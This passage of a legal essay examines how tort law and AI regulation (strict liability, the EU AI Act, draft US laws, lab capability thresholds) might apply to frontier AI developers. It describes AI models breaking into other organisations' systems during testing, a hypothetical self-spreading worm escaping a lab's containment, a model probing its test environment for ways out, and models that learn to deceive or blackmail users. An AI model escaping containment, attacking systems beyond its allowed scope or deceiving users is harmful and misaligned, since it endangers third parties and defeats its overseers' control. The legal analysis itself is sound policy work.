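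Posner also did not think that rerouting the shipments would help, because the hubs of the American rail network are in cities and a detour might mean a longer journey on worse track. He worried, too, about how broadly the railroad's argument would apply. Acrylonitrile ranked only 53rd on a list of the 125 hazardous materials that railways carry in the largest volumes, and the railroad's lawyer conceded that her reasoning covered at least the 52 above it. When she pointed out that Cyanamid was a huge firm and her client a small one that had nearly gone broke that winter, Posner wrote, "Well, so what?" The railroad was left with only its negligence claim.

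On Posner's reasoning, a danger is abnormal only if competence is not enough to control it, where competence means what the best available methods can achieve, not the skill of the particular defendant. Even a highly skilled blaster is therefore strictly liable, while a careless railway is liable only for harm caused by its negligence. The classification can also change over time. If balloonists had learned to control where they landed, the argument for holding them strictly liable would have weakened.

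This is almost the reverse of the peculiar-risk rule as the Californian judges applied it to the tar kettle, where it did not help the building's owner that a careful roofer could control the fire. It is much closer to the English test in *Biffa*. The difference makes sense in America because the peculiar-risk rule makes a second person pay for someone else's carelessness, whereas strict liability makes people pay for harm that nobody could have prevented by taking care, and a court needs a good reason to impose that.

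Sykes thinks the result was sensible but the Restatement's factors are questionable. He would have preferred to dismiss the strict liability claim because the railroad, which was in the same business and handled the car under contract, had assumed the risk. People living near the yard could still have claimed strict liability against Cyanamid under Sykes's reasoning, but not under Posner's. Most victims of an escaped computer worm would be in the same position as those residents.

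### The argument for including frontier AI

Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability depends on the condition that Posner put first. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced model will do what its developer intends, which researchers call the alignment problem. A laboratory could therefore follow the best current practice and still release a dangerous model. People harmed by the model might lose a negligence suit because they could not name a reasonable precaution that the laboratory had failed to take. Weil wants the law to treat training and deploying advanced models as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan also cites him for the view that a stricter standard might apply to general-purpose foundation models than to models built for a single field.

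*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) compares AI with nuclear power because the creators of both admit that they do not fully understand how much harm their creations can do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must have a licence and buy insurance. If an accident costs more than the first layer of insurance covers, every operator pays a share of the rest, up to a limit. For an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up their defences, and victims have to prove only their damage and its cause. Henson would combine strict liability for AI with a similar two-layer insurance scheme.

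Her worked example is a widely used program that predicts which patients need extra care and that favoured White patients over Black ones. She thinks the program arguably meets the six-factor test, though she would limit strict liability to injuries to people, land and personal property. On Posner's reading, the example is weak because a careful developer could have compared the program's scores with the patients' actual health before release, and dangers that such a check would reveal belong under negligence.

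Henson also argues that AI is so unpredictable that its harms are almost impossible to foresee. That helps explain why a negligence suit might fail, but section 20 also requires a foreseeable risk. Supporters of strict liability therefore have to argue that people can foresee the general danger even if they cannot foresee the particular accident. This seems right for the worm test, where nobody can predict which flaw the worm will exploit, but the laboratory built the containment because it knew the worm might escape.

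In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, used the case to argue for strict liability ("ultrahazardous" is an older word for abnormally dangerous). He wrote that safeguards on such models are bound to be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. He suggested that the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for all of the harm.

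Porcaro also complained that OpenAI had tested the model with few safeguards and had taken nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Those facts look like carelessness but, like the broken lid at Blue Island, they do not show that the activity is abnormally dangerous. Showing that would require accidents, or a good reason to expect them, in laboratories that had used the best safeguards available.

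### Draft laws in America and Europe

A legislature can avoid this argument by declaring an activity abnormally dangerous. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a draft law that any American state could adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would apply strict liability to the development, training and release of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

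The draft covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, in a single training run. The number is in brackets, so a state could change it. To be covered, a developer must also develop, maintain or control a model that can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and that is capable of causing a catastrophe. The draft also covers companies that run such a developer from day to day, but not passive investors.

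Strict liability would apply only to catastrophic harm, which the draft defines as any of the following:

- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models.

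A developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had taken reasonable care, or that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Ramakrishnan notes that California already bars defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, each would be liable for the whole harm and could recover shares from the others. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the next five years, including those caused by altered versions. Deployers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would be exempt from the new liability but could still be liable for negligence. A developer could not pass its own liability on to them by contract.

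If the worm from the laboratory's test caused more than $1 billion of property damage and the laboratory had crossed the compute threshold, the laboratory would have to pay however good its containment was. The firm that sorts invoices would owe nothing under the draft. A small company that downloaded a frontier model and trained it to write worms would also owe nothing under the draft, because it had never carried out a large enough training run. In that case, compute is a poor proxy for danger, and the threshold puts strict liability on the wrong firm. The victims could sue the original developer under the draft, but they would have to prove negligence against the company that created the danger.

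The damage thresholds are also strange by common-law standards, because the common law classifies an activity by its risk before anyone gets hurt. The balloonist was strictly liable even though the damage was only some trampled vegetables. Under the draft, a developer whose model causes 99 deaths and no other damage is not strictly liable, even if it took the same risk as a developer whose model causes 100. The thresholds do keep everyday AI accidents out of the new regime, which may make the draft acceptable to a legislature.

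The Future of Life Institute gives its reasons in a two-page companion, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). One is that developing frontier AI carries a high degree of risk "even with safeguards in place", which is the condition Posner would want the institute to prove. The institute also says that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. That complaint is about the companies, and it would apply equally to a careless company in a safe business. Better enforcement of negligence law would partly address it.

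Another of its reasons is that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developers have the evidence. There is some precedent for this reasoning in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), where a petrol lorry exploded in Washington state and killed a woman. The state's highest court imposed strict liability on the transporter, partly because the explosion had also destroyed evidence that might have shown negligence. Posner distinguished *Siegler* because the leaking tank car in his case had survived. An AI developer's records may survive too, though outsiders would need a court's help to see them.

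Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower solution. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the victim could take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would then have to show that it had been careful. This would solve most of the evidence problem while still allowing a careful developer to win. But it would not help the victims of a careful developer, who are the people strict liability is meant to help.

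In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law that divided AI systems by risk. Operators of high-risk systems, listed in an annex, would be strictly liable. They could not escape liability by showing that they had been diligent or that the system had acted autonomously, but they could plead force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control. They would also have to carry insurance, and the text capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. Operators of all other systems would be liable unless they showed that they were not at fault.

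The Parliament's "operators" could include both deployers and developers, if they had some control over the system's risks. The Future of Life Institute would exempt deployers. The Parliament's version seems better suited to harm from how someone sets up a system, while the institute's seems better suited to harm from what the model can do.

The Commission did not adopt the Parliament's plan. In September 2022, it proposed a directive that kept liability based on fault but made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove causation. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The remaining European measure is a revised directive on defective products, which expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under this directive, victims do not have to prove fault, but they do have to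 show that the product was defective. The directive does not treat any AI activity as abnormally dangerous.

Some American legislators would narrow liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February, would exempt a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. Developers that showed these outward signs of competence would get more protection than competent people normally do, since they could escape liability even if they had been negligent.

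### Objections from the case law

Without a new statute, anyone asking a court to impose strict liability on an AI developer has to answer Posner's other reason for ruling against the railroad. Cyanamid had made the chemical and handed it over, but the dangerous activity was transporting it. Posner wrote that a manufacturer is not engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in someone else's hands, even if the danger is foreseeable. A developer that sells its model to others can make the same argument.

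The strength of this defence depends on whether and how the developer releases the model. A developer that sells access to a model on its own computers handles every request and can cut a customer off, which makes it more like the companies that store or carry dangerous chemicals. Courts have sometimes held those companies strictly liable because they have more control than the shipper. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is much more like Cyanamid. A laboratory whose worm escapes during a test has not sold anything, so the defence does not help it. Awkwardly, the developer that gives up all control over its model gets the best protection. The institute's draft avoids this by expressly covering published weights.

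Common usage may be a harder obstacle. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), also in Open Casebook, a friend's ram attacked Jay Rhodes and broke five of his ribs. Rhodes would not accuse his friend of negligence, so he asked the court to make the owners of all rams strictly liable. The Washington Court of Appeals refused. It accepted that rams are more dangerous than ewes, but people have always kept rams for breeding, and the court quoted the Restatement's view that the danger has become "a normal incident of civilized life".

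That case turned on the special rules for animals, but the reasoning is similar, and powerful AI could also become too common for strict liability. Supporters of strict liability can answer that training a frontier model is uncommon even if using one is not. Ramakrishnan himself describes a field dominated by a handful of companies. Judge Moran's approach would help supporters because it counts the people who take part in an activity, regardless of how often they do it or how many customers they have. But this answer weakens as more firms reach the same capabilities, and it does not cover ordinary businesses that use a model.

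Henson would drop the common-usage and place factors for AI. Dropping common usage is a large change, since it is one of the two requirements that remain in section 20, but there is some case for it. Posner thought that a very common activity is unlikely to have dangers that people regard as great and have no means of controlling. That is a reasonable guess about driving, which people have had a century to make safer, but it is much less reliable for a technology that can spread to millions of users before anyone has learned to control it.

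Ramakrishnan's most developed objection is about misuse. A foundation model can help with almost anything, including crimes, and the developer often cannot tell a good use from a bad one. He argues that developers who had to pay for every harmful use might withhold powerful functions that would also do a lot of good. He also thinks specialised forms of liability generally fit such models badly. Negligence can cover releasing a model, testing it carelessly in-house, failing to protect it from theft, or giving a dangerous model to the wrong customer. In each case, a court can ask what a reasonable developer would have done.

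Properly limiting strict liability removes part of the worry about misuse. Under section 519, it covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If what makes a model abnormally dangerous is its ability to help design a biological weapon, the developer is not strictly liable when a customer uses it to write a fraudulent email. The institute's draft is even narrower because it requires a catastrophe. But neither limit protects a developer whose customer does make the weapon. The institute plainly wants that developer to pay, since its first example of catastrophic harm is help with a bioweapon.

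A developer that opposes strict liability because its engineers are highly skilled faces another objection. The chemical industry warned Posner that strict liability would be "devastating". He replied that if careful firms can prevent nearly all spills, it would add only slightly to the cost of their insurance. An AI company that can prevent nearly all accidents would not lose much either, and if it can't, the main condition for strict liability is met. This argument applies best to accidents like the worm's escape and is weaker for misuse, where much depends on what strangers do. Posner himself also thought that if care can prevent the accidents, that is a reason to keep the negligence standard.

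No court appears to have decided whether developing or using an AI model is abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and at the end of July Porcaro still thought it "a matter of time before someone tries to make this case in court". The first plaintiff may have trouble showing that the harm qualifies, as well as the activity. Section 20 covers physical harm, and Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage. A worm that shut down a hospital's ventilators would qualify, but one that only copied its patient records probably would not.

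## AI rules triggered by use or by capability

Legislators and AI companies have already written rules that treat some AI systems as more dangerous than others. The most detailed are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide from its research service, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Danger is the trigger in both cases, but for a system it comes from the job the system is meant to do, and for a model from what the model is able to do, whoever uses it.

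### The European list of high-risk uses

Article 6 of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. In the second, the system is meant for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

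A system is not high-risk merely because it is used in one of these areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, treat the list of uses within each area as exhaustive. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and it may have built the system on another developer's model.

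The skill of the provider or deployer does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. According to the European Commission, human supervision does not affect it either. A hiring system is still high-risk if an experienced recruiter checks everything it produces, because her checks do not change the system's purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, along with accuracy and risk management, so competence does matter to what these obligations involve.

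Article 6(3) exempts a system from the Annex III route if its task meets one of four conditions:

- it is a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review
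- it prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files

All four exemptions rest on the system not materially influencing anyone's decision. The European Commission reads them narrowly. It treats sorting school applications by the grade applied for as procedural, but it does not treat labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" that way, because the label is a judgement. An otherwise exempt component also loses its exemption if it belongs to a larger system, such as a group of cooperating AI agents, whose combined output influences the decision.

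A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemptions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can reclassify the system, and they can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Nobody separately assesses how dangerous the system is. The Californian judges in the tar kettle case could weigh the degree of risk, whereas a provider under Article 6 only has to decide which description its system fits. This makes the classification easier to predict, though it will sometimes not match the actual danger.

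### Two hiring tools

Suppose a company buys a tool that compares applicants' CVs with the job description and shows the recruiter the five best candidates. Annex III covers systems for recruiting and selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers this tool. The recruiter can overrule the ranking, but it is still a main input to her decision, and none of the four conditions for exemption fits a tool that scores people. The tool is therefore high-risk. It would be high-risk even if one of the conditions did fit, because it evaluates people from their personal data, which is profiling, and a system that profiles people cannot be exempt.

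The company also buys a tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and required qualifications into a readable job description. The European Commission would exempt this tool because its task is narrow and procedural. It would not exempt a version that works out the qualifications from a rough outline of the job, because setting the qualifications helps determine who can be hired.

The same general-purpose model could run all of these tools, so they differ only in how they are used. The small firm's invoice sorter is not on the list. The laboratory's worm test is not on it either, because Annex III has no entry for testing whether a model can write malicious software.

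The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In late November 2026, the Commission had still not adopted its final guidelines on classification.

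A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer's CV ranker launched in November 2027 will therefore be exempt from rules that bind an identical one launched in January 2028, even though both pose the same danger to applicants.

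### Models with systemic risk

Article 51, on general-purpose models with systemic risk, is the part of the Act closest to the worm test. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the figure in the Future of Life Institute's draft law. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

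This definition compares models with one another, much as the Alaskan judges compared an icy roof with the ordinary work of roofers, and it has a similar weakness. A model that can write an effective worm may no longer be among the most advanced once a competitor releases a better one, even though it is no less dangerous. The compute figure partly corrects for this because it stays the same until the Commission changes it.

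All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, tell firms that build on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, lists further duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must test the model, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the equipment that houses it from cyberattack. Publishing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties.

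These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The laboratories' own thresholds

AI companies have also set capability thresholds for themselves, which are more specific because each concerns a particular kind of harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of cyber capability. A model is High if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

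OpenAI committed to having sufficient safeguards before deploying a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it must also have them during development. The second commitment suits the worm test better than a release rule would, because the worm can escape before the company has sold anything.

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. The safeguards for CB-1 include filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's weights. A model at CB-2 needs protection against more capable adversaries.

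These levels describe a danger directly, so they do not depend on how a model compares with its rivals. But each company wrote its own definitions, tests its own models against them and can revise them. A developer that sets its own trigger is asking the public to trust its competence and good faith, even though the trigger is based on danger.

### Why each trigger has supporters

Harm from AI usually comes from how somebody uses it. If a CV ranker wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant loses the same job whether the ranker runs on the world's most advanced model or on a simple program that cost almost nothing to train. A capability threshold would miss the simple program. A list of regulated uses would cover it, without burdening the many firms that use powerful models for harmless work. Such a list also suits dangers that depend on the setting, as the tar kettle's did.

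But some dangers arise before anybody uses a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns during training to deceive people. Its users would have little chance of detecting this, and the model might defraud or blackmail them, so it makes little sense to leave the precautions to them. A capability trigger places the duty on the developer, which can examine and change the model. The duty can also apply before the model has any users.

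The two triggers therefore protect people from different things, and a legislature can adopt both, as the EU has. But Ball and Ramakrishnan think both work badly for the most advanced AI, and would rather regulate the largest developers as firms.

### The Texas job advertisement

Their main example of an overreaching use-based rule is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking or opportunities such as employment. Proposals with the same basic framework have appeared in at least a dozen American states.

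Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined "decision" so broadly that it included the minor choices leading up to the final one. They imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm selects who sees the advertisement, so the business might have had to write an impact assessment for using the site. It might have needed another if a language model had helped draft the job description. The business could have avoided these requirements only if a judge had ruled that such results were absurd.

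The example is flawed because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan mention elsewhere in the paper, the bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small businesses. A small firm would probably have had no obligations under the bill for posting the advertisement. The objection still applies to a firm just above the limit, which might understand the site's algorithm no better.

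Job advertising is also not as clearly harmless as they suggest. European lawmakers deliberately included targeted job advertisements in Annex III. If an algorithm shows a vacancy only to people under 35, older people are excluded before anyone reads an application. The European Commission would exempt advertisements that a system matches to a web page's subject, since every visitor to the page can see them. The Commission's exemption for job descriptions covers the language model in the ordinary case, where the recruiter has already chosen the qualifications.

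Better drafting can therefore answer much of the objection, but even the provider of an exempt tool has to document its reasoning and register the tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that paperwork will discourage some firms from using AI, and that in others senior managers will take over every decision about it. They think this would be a loss because the benefits of a general technology come largely from many people experimenting with it. A legislature can reduce the loss by making the exemption easy to recognise and claim.

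### Uses that nobody listed

Whoever writes a list of regulated uses also has to anticipate what people will do with a model that can do almost anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect future models to make entirely new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity possible. Legislators are mostly generalists with little time for the subject, so they will often fail to foresee these activities.

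The Act contains some protection against this. If a provider presents its system as suitable for nearly every purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system as intended for those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service will not help a provider whose advertising promotes that use. Under Article 25, a firm that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. If the small firm adapted its invoice assistant to rank job applicants, it could take on those obligations without changing the underlying model.

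Both provisions cover unexpected products put to listed uses, but not dangerous uses missing from the list. To address those, the Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses without a new Act, subject to certain conditions. This is a reasonable approach when danger emerges gradually, as it might with a new way of scoring tenants, but a poor one when the first serious accident could be very large. The missed deadlines for technical standards also suggest that the European process will not always keep pace.

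The Omnibus adds a more promising kind of rule. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Legal 500, a provider can break the rule without designing its system for this purpose if such material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system to generate such material.

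That rule combines a harmful use with the system's ability to serve it, and it gives the provider and the deployer different duties. Legislators still had to identify the harm in advance, but they did not need to predict which product would cause it or what purpose its provider would claim for it.

### From a test result to a task

A capability threshold may avoid the need for a list, but a deployer can learn very little from it about the danger of a particular task. Suppose the model the small firm uses to sort invoices has reached OpenAI's Critical level, but the firm has given it no internet connection and no power to make payments. The test result shows that the model could do great damage in other circumstances, but using it to sort invoices is no more dangerous than using last year's model.

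The opposite mistake, missing a dangerous system, is more worrying. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an AI system's abilities depend on the software around the model and on how much computation it may use while working on a problem. Dozens of small models working together could be as dangerous as a large one. A skilled autonomous agent paired with a model that can supply dangerous facts about biology could also be riskier than either is alone. Testing each model separately could miss both problems.

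Thresholds based on training compute are even less reliable. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a California bill from that year. They also show that training compute is hard to measure. A regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data, or the parts of a training run that failed and had to be repeated.

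These are good reasons not to rely on compute alone. Article 51 allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that policymakers be able to change both what a threshold measures and where it is set. Testing directly for dangerous abilities avoids the problem with compute. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that researchers yet agree on which abilities to test for or how, and fear that rules triggered by these abilities would discourage developers from looking for them.

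Supporters of capability thresholds can also reply that they never meant thresholds to grade individual tasks. A threshold governs what a developer must do before giving people access to a model, when it cannot know how all of them will use it. The developer might build safeguards into the public version and reserve the riskiest functions for vetted users, so the small firm could still use the model for its invoices. This is a good defence of thresholds as rules for developers, but a deployer who wants to know whether its own task needs special precautions has to look at the tools, permissions and goal it is giving the model.

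### The first attempts at enforcement

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the exemptions have not been tested in practice. The rules on general-purpose models have been enforced for a few months. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

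Mondaq reports that one set of requests went to some of the most advanced developers and covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself.

In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information about the break-ins that OpenAI had disclosed in July and similar ones by an Anthropic model, also during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. This is some evidence that a legal trigger adds something to the companies' own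 policies. The AI Office could demand more information without first showing that anyone had used a model in a forbidden way.

The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report based on one by Bloomberg, says formal proceedings might begin in December or January.

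Any proceedings will have to settle whether the Act applies to these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's Italian report, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

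On the official's reading, if the laboratory used an unreleased model for the worm test, it would have no duties under the Act while it designed the containment and ran the test. Its duties to assess and reduce the risk would begin only if the worm escaped, after containment, the most useful precaution, had already failed.

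## Duties that depend on competence: selection, skill, licensing and vetting

While the laboratory prepares its worm test, the public may have only the engineers' skill to rely on. Other parts of the law deal with skill directly. They require people to choose competent helpers, discourage them from handing dangerous things to incompetent users, expect more of experts, or let only licensed people do certain work.

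### Choosing a contractor and lending a car

Under section 411 of the Second Restatement, a hirer must take reasonable care to choose a competent and careful contractor for work that will endanger third parties unless it is done skilfully. A hirer who doesn't is liable for the resulting physical harm. By a competent contractor, the drafters meant one with the knowledge, experience and equipment that the job needs. How carefully the hirer must check competence depends partly on how much danger bad work would create and on whether the work needs special training. A landlord can hire almost anyone to mow the lawn, but he should ask more questions before hiring someone to rewire the building.

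The contractor's incompetence must also have caused the harm. If a landlord hires an electrician who knows nothing about wiring, and the electrician carelessly drops a hammer on a passer-by, the passer-by cannot recover from the landlord under section 411, because the electrician's ignorance of wiring did not cause the injury.

Section 390 covers negligent entrustment, the claim that failed against the seller of the tar kettle. The supplier must know, or have reason to know, that the recipient's youth, inexperience or some similar weakness makes dangerous use likely. The usual example is lending a car to someone who can't drive. In the Restatement, "reason to know" means the supplier already has facts from which a reasonable person would infer the danger, and it does not require the supplier to investigate.

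A developer that sells model access to thousands of strangers rarely has such facts about any one of them. Questioning every customer closely would give it more facts, but would also make it easier to sue. The rule therefore gives suppliers some reason not to ask, which is an argument for making the questions compulsory when the product is dangerous enough. Another obstacle is that section 390 refers to chattels, meaning movable objects, so a court would have to extend it to cover access to a model over the internet.

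A firm that gives a task to an AI agent also has a selection problem. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment within a few months. The user may not know which methods the agent will choose or whether it will pass some of the work to other agents. People who delegate to other people face similar problems and manage them through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these measures may work badly for agents that make decisions at great speed and scale and in ways nobody can interpret.

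The firm therefore has less information than a building owner who checks a roofer's licence and references. An agent's record on similar tasks is still useful evidence, but a developer can replace the underlying model overnight, and the record then describes a different system.

### Incompetence is no defence

The English courts decided in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837) that people cannot excuse carelessness by pointing to their own poor judgement. Menlove had built a haystack close to Vaughan's cottages. Over several weeks people warned him that it might catch fire by itself, but he said he would chance it. He made a sort of chimney through the stack, but it caught fire anyway and the cottages burned down.

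Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly done his best and should not be liable for lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal replied that a standard based on each person's own judgement would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The court held Menlove to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence.

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced driver. Mrs Weston was having her third lesson from a friend, Mr Nettleship, when she failed to straighten the wheel after a left turn and hit a lamp post. The crash broke his kneecap. Lord Denning said of the learner that "his incompetent best is not good enough". The court halved Nettleship's damages because he had shared control of the car.

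Lord Denning openly took into account that every driver had to be insured, so a finding of liability would compensate the injured person without ruining the learner. That reason does not apply to an uninsured firm. The other reasons do: victims cannot choose who injures them, courts cannot easily measure each defendant's abilities, and beginners can often get help or leave the task alone. The small firm where nobody knows much about AI would therefore get no allowance for its ignorance if its invoice sorter hurt someone.

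American courts make an allowance for children by comparing them with careful children of the same age. They withdraw it when a child drives a car or does something else dangerous that is normally reserved for adults. So even where courts excuse incompetence, they stop doing so when the task is dangerous enough.

### What the law expects of experts

The Third Restatement treats skill or knowledge beyond what most people have as one of the circumstances to consider in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. A chemist who recognises a dangerous smell has to act on it, although her neighbour might reasonably ignore it. Likewise, a laboratory that has seen its model probe a test environment for ways out must take account of this, even if no other developer could have known.

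One objection is that this discourages the people best able to do the work. Suppose an agent sold as a tax specialist had to match a competent tax adviser, while a general assistant answering the same question only had to match an ordinary person. A skilled firm might then prefer to sell the general assistant, and customers would get worse advice. This is a good objection to a standard that depends on the product's label. It is weaker if the standard depends on the job, so that any system offered for tax advice has to meet it.

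The most developed rules for experts are those for doctors and lawyers. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks whether these rules should also apply to people who build AI models. A jury in an ordinary negligence case can decide that a whole trade has been too careless, but in a malpractice case it can only decide whether the defendant departed from the customs of the profession, which experts usually have to describe. A doctor may even follow a school of thought that most doctors reject.

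Choi therefore denies that the professional standard is simply a higher one. The customs of a profession may demand more than a jury would, or less. In his view, courts should defer to custom when three conditions hold:

- the work requires a lot of judgement because the underlying science is uncertain
- the uncertainty makes some bad outcomes inevitable
- society needs the service even though it sometimes goes wrong

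None of these conditions depends on the individual practitioner's ability. Choi writes that the focus is on "the nature of the work, not of the professional", and points out that doctors and lawyers had little prestige when courts developed the doctrine. Courts adopted it because jurors too easily blame a doctor whose patient dies. So even the rule most closely associated with expertise is triggered by the nature of the task.

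AI development meets Choi's conditions only partly. Developers choose many settings by trial and error, but he thinks the range of choices is fairly narrow in practice and that errors in AI systems are easier to measure than errors in conventional software. He accepts that some harm is unavoidable. But he did not think society yet depended on AI services, so he favoured strict liability for the time being.

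Choi models this on aviation. In 1938, the First Restatement classed flying as ultrahazardous because pilots could not control aeroplanes as reliably as drivers controlled cars, a crash could do serious harm, and flying was neither common nor essential. He expects courts to relax the rule for AI as society comes to depend on it. They could then apply the professional standard where developers have to use judgement, and ordinary negligence where experts agree on basic precautions.

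The condition about society's needs could change quickly, and a court that followed Choi would then have to decide whose customs count. Medical customs come from many thousands of practitioners, but the customs of frontier AI are the habits of a few competing companies. Choi acknowledges the complaint that professionals sometimes protect one another with a "conspiracy of silence". With so few AI companies, that protection would not require a conspiracy, because a precaution that none of them takes cannot be customary.

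### Licences

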